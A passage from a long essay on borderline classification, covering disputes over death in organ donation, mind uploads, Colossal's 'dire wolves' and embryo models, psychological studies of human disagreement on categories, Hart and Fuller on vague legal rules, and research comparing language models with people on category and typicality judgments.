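People also disagree about whether a donor is still dead during normothermic regional perfusion. In this procedure, doctors withdraw life support, wait for the heart to stop and declare death. They then clamp the blood vessels that lead to the brain and use a pump to restore circulation to the organs they want to transplant. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist, told NPR in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) that declaring death by circulatory criteria means giving up on restoring circulation, yet these surgeons restore it. She thinks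 they take organs from people who are no longer dead. Supporters reply that the pump revives parts of the body, not the donor.

The clamps keep the donor's brain dead while the pump restores circulation, whose loss was the original reason for declaring death. In OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025), the US transplant network acknowledged verified cases where the clamps failed and blood reached the brain again, though it described them as extremely rare. On November 6, 2026, its board approved the first national rules for the procedure, effective a month later. Surgeons must now cut openings in the vessels as well as clamp them, so that any blood that gets past the clamp drains away. This addresses the risk to donors but doesn't settle whether they were dead.

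In a 2025 New York Times essay, reprinted as DT Next's *Life after death*, the heart specialists Sandeep Jauhar, Snehal Patel and Deane Smith proposed removing the question by extending the legal definition of brain death to irreversibly comatose patients on life support. These patients would then count as dead before surgery began, so restarting their circulation would raise no difficulty and more organs would be usable. They also argued, much as Veatch had, that consciousness, memory, intention and desire are what matter most about being alive. They quoted a sentence about the great need for the organs of the hopelessly comatose, which the Harvard committee had cut from a draft of its report after a reviewer objected. Religion News Service's *Let's stop pretending human beings are dead when they are clearly alive* (2025) criticized the proposal and argued that the transplant system already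 uses a badly mistaken definition of death, since some retrieval teams have waited as little as two minutes after the heart stops before declaring a patient dead.

A more ordinary conflict is now before a Dallas court. *Judge Orders Brain-Dead Woman Kept Alive to Take Her Organs* (Smith, 2026), an opinion column critical of the case, quotes local reports that a woman who had registered as a donor was declared brain dead and her family refused donation. The hospital sided with the family, and the organ-procurement organization sued. In November 2026 a judge ordered the hospital to keep her on a ventilator and help recover her organs, pending a hearing in December. The column's headline describes her as "kept alive", although she is legally dead.

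### Uploads

Nobody has uploaded a human mind. The usual proposal is to scan a brain in enough detail to capture how its neurons work together, then run a simulation of it on a computer. So far, each person's memories, personality and stream of experience have always come with one living body. An upload could have the memories and personality without the body, and several copies could exist at once.

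Whether an upload is a surviving person depends partly on whether it is conscious. In his 2010 essay *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers says he thinks it probably would be. He imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behavior never changes, so they go on reporting that colors look vivid. If the finished system has no experience, either consciousness vanished when a single neuron was replaced, or it faded while the person kept sincerely describing it as vivid. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness survives the replacement.

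The opposing view is that a simulation of a brain need not do what a brain does. John Searle, another philosopher, pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. If consciousness is something living tissue produces, like digestion, then a perfect simulation might describe consciousness without being conscious. Chalmers would answer that the chips in his example do more than describe a brain, since they send real signals and move real limbs. But he has to assume that only the job each neuron does matters for consciousness, which Searle denied.

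If the upload is conscious, is it the person who was scanned? Chalmers gives an argument on each side. If the scan leaves the brain unharmed, the original person goes home while the upload starts running. Most of us would say that the person who went home is the original, so the upload is somebody else. Destroying the brain during the scan would not seem to change who the upload is, only whether the original survives.

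In an argument that a person could survive uploading, Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a brain with artificial parts each month. The person seems clearly to survive the first month, and no later month seems to be the one in which they die. After 100 months the whole brain is artificial. If the person survives that, it is hard to see why making the same replacements in an hour would kill them.

Arguments from small steps can lead to false conclusions. The same reasoning would show that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed, one at a time. Chalmers's argument about gradual uploading is better because the person's thoughts and memories stay the same throughout and only the material changes. People who think a person is a continuing psychology can therefore say that nothing is gradually lost. But philosophers such as Eric Olson hold that we are animals and that an animal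 cannot move into a computer, however slowly, so they think something is lost at every step. The argument therefore mostly persuades people who already think survival depends on psychology. Chalmers regards gradual replacement as the safest way to upload. Derek Parfit thought that some questions about survival have no hidden answer.

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked academic philosophers whether someone survives having their brain replaced by a digital emulation. About 54% accepted or leaned toward "death" and 27% toward "survival". They were more evenly split about a teleporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, with about 40% for death and 35% for survival. Yet about 44% favored a psychological account of personal identity and only 19% a biological one. Apparently many philosophers who favor a psychological account either doubt that an emulation would have the right psychology or think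 that copying breaks the connection to the original person.

Lay people also give weight to psychology. Sergey Blok, George Newman and Lance Rips told participants about Jim, an accountant who has an accident, after which surgeons transplant his brain into a robot. Participants were much more likely to say the robot was still Jim if his memories survived the operation. Lay people may also be less troubled by copies than philosophers are. In a series of studies by Sara Weaver and John Turri, participants consistently judged that one person was in two places at once. Anyone who accepts this can believe both that the original went home and that the upload is the same person, which makes Chalmers's argument against survival much weaker.

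Approval of uploading varies with traits that have no obvious bearing on whether the uploaded person survives. In 2018 Michael Laakasuo and colleagues reported studies with 952 participants, who read about a scientist transferring his mind out of his body. Those who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who valued purity more, condemned the transfer more strongly. People familiar with science fiction approved of it more.

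If uploading worked, it would quickly raise practical questions. A clinic that destroyed a brain while scanning it would be either treating the patient or killing them. The upload might keep the patient's house and marriage, or it might be a different person who remembers them. Switching it off could be anything from closing a program to murder. An answer to one of these questions may not settle the others. Someone who thinks the patient died in the scanner could still think it wrong to delete the conscious being that woke up afterwards.

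### Dire wolves

In April 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences announced the birth of three dire wolves. The dire wolf, a large North American predator, died out more than 10,000 years ago. Colossal's scientists recovered DNA from an ancient tooth and skull and compared it with the grey wolf genome. They then made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, cloned the cells using dog eggs, and had dogs carry the pups. Fifteen of the edits copied variants found in dire wolves. The pups have pale coats and should grow larger than ordinary grey wolves.

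An animal's ancestry, genome, appearance and place in an ecosystem normally indicate the same species, so biologists seldom have to choose between them. They do have to choose when classifying Colossal's pups, which are grey wolves by descent. A 2021 genetic study led by Angela Perri estimated that the ancestors of dire wolves separated from those of living wolves about 5.7 million years ago. Colossal said the DNA of dire wolves and grey wolves is 99.5% identical. The remaining 0.5% amounts to some 12 million differences in a genome of about 2.4 billion letters, and Colossal made 20 edits.

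Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, defended the name by arguing that species are human categories and that an animal that looks like a dire wolf can be called one. The company describes its aim as "functional de-extinction", which means producing an animal that resembles an extinct species and carries its key genes. A month later Shapiro told New Scientist that the pups were cloned grey wolves with 20 edits, and that "dire wolf" was a colloquial name. She had discovered nothing new about the animals in between, and the two descriptions are compatible.

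The canid specialists of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main global list of threatened species, concluded that the pups are neither dire wolves nor even a proxy for them. The IUCN's 2016 guidelines use "proxy" for a substitute that could benefit conservation, for instance by filling the extinct animal's ecological role. The specialists saw no such benefit and worried that the publicity could harm the protection of living wolves.

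There was some reason to worry that if editing a living relative counted as restoring a species, extinction would become less serious and habitat protection easier to give up. On the day the dire wolf's revival was announced, the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, welcomed it and complained that species rarely leave the endangered list. He later suggested that people anxious about losing a species could now bring it back. Someone who wants to see what a dire wolf might have looked like has much less reason to care about the 12 million genetic differences.

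Ordinary people do not sort animals only by appearance. In a 1980s experiment, the psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look and smell like a skunk. The youngest children mostly said it was now a skunk, but older children insisted it was still a raccoon. By that standard, a wolf altered to look like a dire wolf is still a wolf. The comparison is limited, though, because Colossal changed the wolf's genes, while the doctors in Keil's story changed only the raccoon's surface. Nobody knows how many genetic edits it would take for most people to change their answer.

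### Embryo models

A human embryo used to come only from a sperm fertilizing an egg. It also had a typical structure and, if it was healthy and reached a womb, a chance of becoming a baby. Biologists can now produce much of that structure from stem cells. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew models without sperm, eggs or a womb that resembled a human embryo 14 days after fertilization, including the tissues that would form a yolk sac and placenta. Only a small percentage of the clusters of stem cells organized themselves properly.

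Calling an embryo model an "embryo" would subject it to different rules. In Britain, scientists need a license to work on human embryos and may not keep one alive past 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future body's axis. The United States bars federal funding for research that destroys embryos, and its legal definition of an embryo includes organisms made from ordinary human body cells. If an embryo model is not an embryo, researchers can make thousands and study the weeks in which many pregnancies fail.

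The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, maintains that these models are not embryos. Its 2021 guidelines nevertheless separated "integrated" models, which include the supporting tissues and might develop further, from simpler ones that needed less oversight. The society dropped that distinction in 2025 because newer models did not fit neatly into either group. All three-dimensional models now need a scientific justification, a planned end point and appropriate review. Nobody may put one in a human or animal womb, or grow one in the laboratory to the point where it might be viable.

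Australia reached a different classification. Its law defines an embryo to include any entity with a human genome whose organized development could reach the primitive streak stage, however that development began. In 2021 a team led from Monash University turned adult skin cells into "iBlastoids", which resemble an embryo about five days after fertilization. The national licensing committee decided that iBlastoids were embryos under the law, so researchers in Australia need a license to make them. Many scientists objected that iBlastoids lack features of a real embryo and probably could not develop much further.

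There is a case for judging an embryo model by its potential, since the chance of becoming a person is one of the main reasons for protecting embryos. But the decisive test of a human model would be to put it into someone's womb, which almost everyone thinks should be forbidden. Animal experiments provide a little evidence. In 2023, researchers in China transferred models made from monkey stem cells into eight monkeys. Three showed early signs of pregnancy, but none of the models became a fetus.

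In 2023, Nicolas Rivron and colleagues proposed getting round this by treating human models as embryos once they can develop faithfully in the laboratory to a given stage and equivalent animal models have produced living, fertile animals. This gives regulators something to measure in advance, but it will not persuade people who care about something other than potential. Someone who objects to embryo research because embryos are conceived by two parents might still not count a model with full potential as an embryo, and someone who objects to using anything that looks like early human life may find today's models already too close.

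### How far facts could settle each case

New facts would help most with embryo models. Several of the competing rules already refer to potential, so a successful pregnancy from an embryo model in monkeys would change how people who accept those rules classify the human models. People would still have to decide how much potential is enough, and whether potential should be the test.

Better examinations could show whether any part of the brain still works in a patient diagnosed as brain-dead, and might have settled what happened to McMath. But the history suggests that facts influence the definition of death less than one might expect. The discovery that brain-dead bodies could survive for years greatly weakened the original biological justification for brain death, and many of its defenders justified it by the loss of consciousness instead. Others took the same discovery as proof that these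 patients are alive. A single definition is also used to decide when treatment may stop, when surgeons may take organs and when a spouse is widowed. Lawmakers could answer those questions separately, as New York and California partly do by requiring hospitals to give objecting families some time before withdrawing support from a legally dead patient.

The dire wolf dispute is the easiest to deal with, and the fewest important facts are missing. Both sides know roughly what Colossal changed. "Edited grey wolf" describes the animals accurately, and conservation agencies can decide how to treat them without waiting for agreement on what a species is. The remaining argument is whether an animal like this makes up for an extinction, which depends on what people wanted to save.

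Uploads are harder because one of the most important questions, whether they are conscious, may have a factual answer that nobody knows how to obtain. A faithful simulation would say it was conscious whether or not it was, so asking it would prove little. Even a reliable test for consciousness would not settle whether the upload was the person who was scanned. In Chalmers's example of the harmless scan, even if we stipulate that the original person and the upload are both conscious and remember the same childhood, people would still disagree about whether one person had survived twice or a second person had just begun.

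## Do people agree on borderline cases, and is there a right answer to match?

People have religious, legal and financial reasons to disagree about death, embryos and uploads, but even without such reasons, they disagree about whether bookends are furniture. Psychologists have measured these disagreements since the 1970s, mostly with everyday words and items that nobody feels strongly about. Designers who want a machine to match human judgment on borderline cases therefore have to decide whose judgment it should match.

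### How often people disagree

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 Princeton undergraduates 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the item belonged to the category. The students answered the same questions again about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The first group agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about highly typical members, such as a chair for furniture, and about unrelated items, such as a cucumber for furniture. They often disagreed with each other and changed their own answers about items of middling typicality, such as bookends.

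*A probabilistic threshold model* (Verheyen, Hampton and Storms, 2010) gives an example from the original data. Everyone agreed in both sessions that a car is a vehicle and an apartment is not. For a parachute, 52% of the answers were yes, and 30% of the students changed their answer between sessions.

*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, by Verheyen, White and Égré, reports that over the whole list, 17% of answers went against the majority and students changed 12% of their answers. When Hampton and two colleagues repeated the exercise in 2006, they got 19% and 10%. Both rates would be much lower for the things people come across day to day, because these lists contain many doubtful items.

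Comparing the two rates shows that people are partly unsure and partly have settled opinions that differ from one person to the next. Suppose everyone had the same probability *p* of saying yes to an item and decided afresh each time. Then a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them would change their answer, which is at least the share who give the minority answer. Students went against the majority 17% of the time, so they would have changed at least 17% of their answers, but they changed only 12%. About half of them would have changed their answer about the parachute, but only 30% did.

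Verheyen, Hampton and Storms describe both effects with an equation from aptitude testing:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β − θ)))

Here β is the item's similarity to the category, θ is the person's threshold, and α controls how steeply the probability rises as similarity passes the threshold. In an invented example, α is 1.5, a lenient person's threshold is −1 and a strict person's is 1. If an item's similarity is 0, the lenient person says yes 82% of the time and the strict person 18%. If the similarity is 5, both say yes more than 99% of the time. In a population with equal numbers of each, half the answers about the first item would be yes, and about 30% of people would change their answer when asked again. Both figures are very close to the results for the parachute.

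People can also use different criteria. Someone who thinks sports are competitive games will count chess, while someone who thinks they require physical effort will not. To find out whether one person ever switches between such standards, Verheyen, White and Égré had 60 Belgian students classify 132 items twice, about a month apart. Three of the six categories were ordinary, such as fish and tools, and three were improvised, such as things to rescue from a burning house. Students changed 16% of their answers for the ordinary categories and 19% for the improvised ones. Every student gave the same answer both times for only eight items, all of them clear members, including goldfish, tennis and, for the burning house, people.

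A statistical model then divided the students into two groups for each category, according to which items they favoured. In the second session, 73% of the students fell into a different group for at least one category. That figure is high partly because each student had six chances to switch. Among students who changed any answers in a given category, between 12% and 28% switched groups. Still, someone who calls chess a sport in March but not in April may have been using a different idea of sport, not just requiring more evidence before saying yes.

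Telling people what a classification is for may not reduce their disagreement about borderline cases, even though the purpose might change an answer. For example, someone might count a television as furniture when furnishing a living room but not when planning electrical outlets. Hampton reports that he and Danièle Dubois tested this in 1996 by giving some participants a detailed scenario and others none. The scenarios made no difference to how much people disagreed or how often they changed their answers. This should worry designers who hope that a fuller instruction will settle borderline cases, although people might think more carefully about an instruction with real consequences than about a story about furniture.

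### How predictable the disagreement is

A machine could in principle learn to predict what share of people will put an item in a category. In Hampton's reanalysis of McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, average typicality alone accounted for about 86% of the variation in how many people said yes. Some of that variation was easy to predict because the list included clear non-members, such as a car for "animal". But among the 324 items to which between 5% and 95% of people said yes, the predicted and actual shares still had a correlation of 0.85.

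Thirty-six items were a long way from the curve. To find out why, Hampton asked 20 students at the University of Chicago more questions about every item. Their answers supported the three reasons mentioned earlier: unfamiliarity, loose association and technical knowledge. For example, people accepted the little-known lamprey as a fish despite rating it untypical, and rejected orange juice as a fruit despite rating it typical. People could also exclude a manufactured object because it fit another category better. A refrigerator, for instance, is arguably better described as an appliance than as furniture. Rival categories made no significant difference over the whole list, but the other three factors did, and together with typicality they accounted for 81% of the variation among the borderline items.

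The students' appeals to technical knowledge were not very reliable. The items that some called "only technically" fish were often the ones that others called "technically not" fish, such as the tadpole, shark, stingray and seahorse. They may have felt that biology had an answer without knowing what it was. Even people who know the biological rule do not always follow it. In an earlier experiment, Hampton described an animal whose parents were both zebras but which looked and behaved exactly like a horse because of a special diet. Only a third of participants said it was really a zebra.

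### How many concepts share a word

People who classify most things alike may still think about a category differently. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count the different concepts that people attach to the same word. They assigned half of their 1,799 US participants to a set of ten animals and half to a set of ten US politicians. Each participant got one member of the set, such as a finch, and chose which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more similar to it. Participants saw each of the 36 possible pairs twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

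The researchers then grouped participants who had answered alike. Their statistical method allowed for people's inconsistency and added groups only if they explained the answers much better. It found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. A sample of this size would miss rare versions, so they also used a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from the animals they have caught. This gave 5 to 50 versions per word. Marti and colleagues sum this up as at least ten to thirty variants, even for common nouns. In a second experiment, 1,000 new participants answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a seal is graceful, and the number of groups was similar.

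Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. Their guesses stayed at about two thirds almost regardless of how many actually agreed, rising only when real agreement was above about 80%. Most people who gave a very rare answer still thought the majority shared it.

This misjudgment matters more for value transfer than the number of variants. A designer who labels examples for a machine will tend to assume that most people would label them the same way, and will not notice which labels are disputed. The number of variants is harder to apply because the experiment measured how similar people think things are, not which things they put in a category. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still call the same birds finches.

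Marti and colleagues also report that two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time, ranging from 33% to 62% across words. This figure cannot be simple agreement on a choice between two options, because if a share *p* of people choose one option, random pairs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half. The grouping analysis is better evidence that people really differ.

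### Understanding without agreement

Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, argue that people can converse despite such variation because conversation does not require shared concepts. They borrow an example of two people, one who has only met chihuahua-sized dogs and one who has only met large working dogs. Each can say that they have a dog at home, or that they got it from a shelter, and their concepts are compatible in the sense that nothing they say reveals the difference. Kabbach and Herbelot conclude that communication is better described as avoiding conflict than as maximizing agreement.

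Kabbach and Herbelot tested the idea on computer models that represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it. Models built from different collections of text stood in for speakers with different experiences. They adjusted the models to agree better with people's similarity ratings for a list of word pairs. This nearly always improved the match on the list, but it did not consistently make the models more alike overall. These models are much simpler than today's language models, but the result is still a reason to be careful about inferring that two systems organize the world in the same way because they agree on a list of test items.

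The two dog owners can talk without trouble because nothing depends on the size of the dog. If one offered to carry the other's dog home in a handbag, they would soon discover the misunderstanding, and it would be harmless. Differences in word choice caused more trouble when people tried to control early computer systems by typing verbs. Kabbach and Herbelot cite research in which people chose the same word for the same function only 7% to 18% of the time, which made such systems practically unusable. A machine told to protect living people also has to act on the word. If its concept differs from its designers' and it does not check with them first, they may find out only from what it does.

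### The core and margin of a rule

Judges have to apply words with unclear boundaries. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly forbids cars, but perhaps not bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) argued that a general word must have a core of standard cases that nobody doubts, because otherwise people could not use it to communicate. Around the core is a "penumbra", or margin, of debatable cases that share some features with the standard ones and lack others. Logic cannot settle these cases, because a judge must interpret the word before deducing anything from the rule. Somebody has to take responsibility for deciding, and a good decision depends on what the rule ought to achieve.

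Hart also describes a judge who does not see that there is a choice to make. This judge thinks of an ordinary car, notices that it runs on land, can carry a person and moves under its own power, and treats those three features as the definition of a vehicle. The judge then has to ban an electric toy car and let in bicycles, regardless of the rule's purpose. A machine that learned "living person" as the shortest rule fitting its examples would make the same kind of mistake. But Hart also thought that in criminal law it may be fairer to use the meaning that would first occur to an ordinary person, even if this sometimes defeats the purpose of the law.

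Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and fidelity to law*, replied that people interpret a law by asking what the whole provision is for, rather than by looking for standard instances of single words. His counterexample was a working military truck that some residents want to put in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is doubtful whether the rule should keep it out. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller wanted to show that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

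Hart's distinction still holds as an account of classification, because everyone agrees that the truck is a vehicle. But matching people on typical cases may not be enough, because a machine could classify the truck correctly and still do something the rule's writers would not have wanted.

### Disputes about how to use a word

Two people can know all the facts about chess and still argue over whether it is a sport. The philosophers Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, think that people in such arguments may well mean different things by the word but often still have a real disagreement about how people ought to use it. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation. It is usually tacit, and the speakers may not realize they are doing it.

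If a city funds sports clubs, the chess club and the rowing club can agree about every detail of what chess players do and still argue about whether chess is a "sport", and that argument will decide who gets a grant. The dispute over brain death is partly like this, since calling a patient dead affects what doctors may do next. Sundell and Plunkett's *Metalinguistic Negotiation* includes among such disputes arguments about how to make a vague word precise, which covers many borderline cases.

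On this account, a yes-or-no answer about a borderline case can propose how people should use a word as well as report how they do use it. A survey can count these proposals, but the count alone isn't enough to tell what people were trying to achieve. Collecting their reasons would be a better way to teach a machine what each side cares about.

Marques objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Examples are easy to think of. Two engineers can negotiate over what to call a component although they value all the same things, and people who use "torture" in exactly the same way can still disagree about whether it is ever justified. So a machine could use every word as we would like it to and still miss much of what we value.

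### Questions with no further answer

Some borderline cases may have no right answer to discover. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Is it the same club, or a new one just like it? If the old rules don't cover how the club could be revived, someone could know everything that happened and still be unable to answer. Parfit calls such a question empty. "Same club" and "new club" are two descriptions of the same events, and people can choose between them without discovering anything.

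Parfit thought that questions about personal survival could be empty as well. He imagined surgeons replacing a person's cells so that the more they replace, the more the result resembles Greta Garbo. The person clearly survives if very few cells are replaced and is gone if all of them are. Parfit found it hard to believe that survival turns into death at some critical percentage. For cases in the middle, he thought that once we knew how much of the person's memory and character would remain, we could have nothing more to learn about whether the person would survive.

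The choice still matters. Parfit held that what matters is the continuation of a person's psychology, which comes in degrees, so we can still ask how much of it there will be. Designers could similarly leave open whether an upload is the same person and ask instead whether it can suffer, what it remembers and what it wants.

Many people resist this when they imagine being the patient. If someone will be in pain after the operation, it seems either I will feel it or I won't. Parfit thought this conviction was mistaken, though he admitted it was hard to shake off.

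### Answers nobody has found yet

Other borderline cases have a right answer that people don't know. In his instructions to the Chicago students, Hampton used the kangaroo as a possible example of an animal that is technically not a mammal, and he later learned that marsupials are mammals. If he had surveyed the students about kangaroos and they had divided evenly, it would have been wrong to conclude that the question had no answer. Doubts about whether a patient will recover, or whether an embryo model could develop into a baby, are also of this kind.

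Some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, go much further and argue that even words like "tall" and "heap" have exact boundaries, but that we cannot know where they are because tiny changes in how people use a word would move them. On this view, there is a correct answer about the parachute. But nobody could use that answer to label an example for a machine, so it makes little difference to designers whether Williamson is right.

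The possibility of undiscovered moral answers matters more. In societies that practised slavery, many people denied that slaves were fully persons with rights of their own. Most people now think this view was wrong, rather than an acceptable alternative way to draw a vague boundary. If they are right, people can agree widely about a value-laden boundary and still be mistaken, and a machine that matched their judgments perfectly would copy the mistake. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can make nearly the same point by asking what people would think if they were better informed and had listened to the slaves.

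### Three targets for a machine

A machine could try to match the majority verdict. This is simple to measure and gives one answer for each item, and for words like "furniture" it is usually good enough. But the majority verdict is unstable when opinion is closely divided. If 52% of people think a parachute is a vehicle, a new random sample of 30 will contain more people who disagree than agree about a third of the time. The majority may also be badly informed. Most respondents in the Ohio survey classified a comatose patient as dead, so a machine that followed them would classify many living patients as dead.

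A machine could instead match the spread of verdicts by predicting that 52% of people would call a parachute a vehicle. Hampton uses the share of people who say yes to measure how far an item belongs to a category. The prediction would show that people disagree, which would be useful to a judge who consults a language model about the ordinary meaning of a contract. Scoring machines against this share also penalizes false confidence, because a machine that is certain a parachute is a vehicle matches the majority but is far from 52%.

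The share of people who give each answer doesn't show whether they are unsure or firmly divided. An even split could mean that everyone is guessing, in which case half of them would change their answer next month, or that there are two camps whose members never change their minds. The designers would have to ask people twice to find out. Even then, the machine must either switch off a ventilator or leave it on, so somebody must decide how large a minority is enough to stop it from switching the ventilator off.

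The remaining target is the procedure people use to settle such cases. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted new criteria for planets and reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet, though nothing about Pluto had changed. A machine with this target would have reclassified Pluto as soon as the criteria changed, no matter how many people still thought of it as the ninth planet.

A procedure can also disagree with a survey when both are meant to follow ordinary usage. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, reasoning that the law should use the ordinary meaning of words rather than the botanical one. Yet Noba's *Categories and Concepts* describes a study by Hampton in which participants narrowly excluded tomatoes from the vegetables. Those participants answered many decades later and were not thinking about taxes, so their answers do not prove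 the court wrong. The ruling also applied only to taxes, so a machine that used it to classify tomatoes in a botany exam would give the wrong answer.

Following a procedure suits value-laden boundaries best, because it lets people hear reasons, consult experts, correct earlier mistakes and deal with cases nobody had considered. But a machine that needs an answer before the procedure has finished must either wait or predict the result, and its prediction is only as good as its model of how people would reason. It would also need to know whose procedure counts, since the same patient can be legally dead in one state and alive in another. There is no established procedure for uploads yet, so the machine would have to predict how an institution that does not yet exist would rule.

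## Do machines match people on typical cases and differ on borderline ones?

A model will nearly always agree with people less on borderline cases than on typical ones, because people also agree with each other less on borderline cases. If two experts give the same answer to a hard question 60% of the time, a model that matches each of them 60% of the time is as close to them as they are to each other. It would be more worrying if a model differed from people more than they differ from one another, or differed from them on cases they find easy. Researchers have compared people with language models on everyday categories, insurance disputes, word meanings and moral dilemmas, and have found examples of both.

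### Everyday categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with data that Rosch and then McCloskey and Glucksberg collected in the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers examined the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words, rather than asking the models questions. Words that people use in similar ways usually have similar embeddings. A clustering program grouped items with similar embeddings, and the researchers scored how well these groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

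Every model scored above chance. The average score was about 0.45 for a model's initial embeddings and about 0.55 for whichever later stage of processing matched people best. Model size hardly affected the score. BERT, a small model that Google released in 2018, scored 0.60, which equalled or beat the scores of models a hundred times larger. Grouping chairs with tables and robins with sparrows apparently takes little more than knowing which words appear in similar contexts.

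The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how similar their embeddings were to that of their category's name, then compared this ranking with people's ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. Most models scored below 0.2, and BERT reached 0.38. The processing stages that grouped the items best were even worse at ordering them by typicality.

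These models grouped items roughly as people do but ordered the members of each group quite differently, which complicates the idea that machines differ from people only on borderline cases. On Hampton's account, typicality and membership both depend on similarity to a category's typical members, so the models will probably differ from people on borderline cases too. If a model ranks items by similarity in a different order than people do, no threshold for membership will make its category boundary match theirs.

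However, the method may understate how much information the models hold about categories. An item's similarity to the word "furniture" is a crude measure of how good an example of furniture it is, and a model does much more processing before it answers a question. Shani and colleagues also needed access to the models' internals, so they could test only open models, not GPT-5 or Claude. Their results show how these models represent words, but don't establish how a model would answer if asked whether bookends are furniture.

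Studies using other methods have also found imperfect agreement. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), which tested Italian categories, reports that earlier studies had found only a moderate correlation between people's and models' typicality judgments. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) describes models differing from people on questions where people mostly agree. Asked which of two words is closer to "cat", people strongly preferred "meow" to "rat", and for "dryer" they preferred "lint" to "dishwasher". Models tended to choose "rat" and "dishwasher". The models may have been matching things of the same type while people matched things that go together, but a handful of examples can't establish that.

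When asked for an example of a category, models nearly always give one that people would accept. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, usually eight times per model. Twenty of the categories also appear in earlier research that recorded the first example each person thought of. In those categories, the most common answer made up, on average, 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's. "Oak" accounted for 95% of the trees named by models and 31% of those named by people.

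The models almost never gave the answers that were less common among people. "Orange" was 14% of people's fruits but only 3 of the models' 828. "Tomato" was 11% of people's vegetables and 0.2% of the models', although this may be because tomatoes are botanically fruits. When Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer, 92% of those answers had also been given by at least one person. Yet the most common answer was the same for models and people in only 5 of the 14 categories with full human data. The comparison is rough, because the people were American students around 2004 and were listing as many examples as they could. It also covers only which examples are named, and a model that never names "tomato" might still accept it as a vegetable.

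Much of this uniformity seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one open model, the share of answers that matched the most common answer rose from 23% to 54% when its developers trained it on examples of good replies. Before this training, the model already tended to rank that answer as the most likely, so the training mostly made it give that answer more consistently.

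### Typical events and insurance claims

Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, asked people and models directly about typicality, using events instead of objects. Each of their 2,354 sets contains an everyday event, a typical sequel and a less typical one. In one set, someone thanks her boss. The typical sequel is that she means it, and the less typical one is that she is in tears. Three people rated how likely each sequel was. The researchers also obtained ratings from 10 models in 28 configurations, some of which let the model reason before answering.

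They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Only OpenAI's GPT-5.4, when allowed to reason, had a kappa above 0.4 on both kinds of sequel, with 0.43 for the typical ones and 0.51 for the less typical ones. Chi and colleagues conclude that people and models mostly do not share knowledge of which events are typical.

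That conclusion may be too strong, because kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose people rate 90% of the typical sequels as likely, a model does the same, and they agree on 90% of the items. Chance would produce 82% agreement, so kappa would be only 0.44. The items were also less clear than their labels suggest. At least two of the three people rated the typical sequel as likely and at least two rated the other as unlikely in only 36% of the newly written sets. Some of the apparent ignorance of typical events is therefore probably disagreement about doubtful ones.

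A model may also have learned more than its answers to direct questions show. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) used models' internal representations to predict what proportion of people would call an event probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, and concluded that the representations reflect human judgments of plausibility.

Insurance disputes are closer to the borderline cases that matter in practice, because the payout depends on what a word in the policy includes. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, used 138 invented disputes based on real contracts. In one, a policy covers "car accessories" and a minor accident has damaged a GPS device in the car. An earlier team had put the disputes to 1,338 Americans, about 30 for each dispute. Purushothama's team gave the same disputes to 15 models and asked each question in nine wordings. Some wordings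 only swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", while others asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered.

Rewording the question often reversed the verdict. Models gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. When "Do you agree that he is covered?" became "Do you agree that he is not covered?", the share of disputes in which the largest Llama models found for the customer changed by about 45 percentage points. Three models gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes when asked the plainest version of the question.

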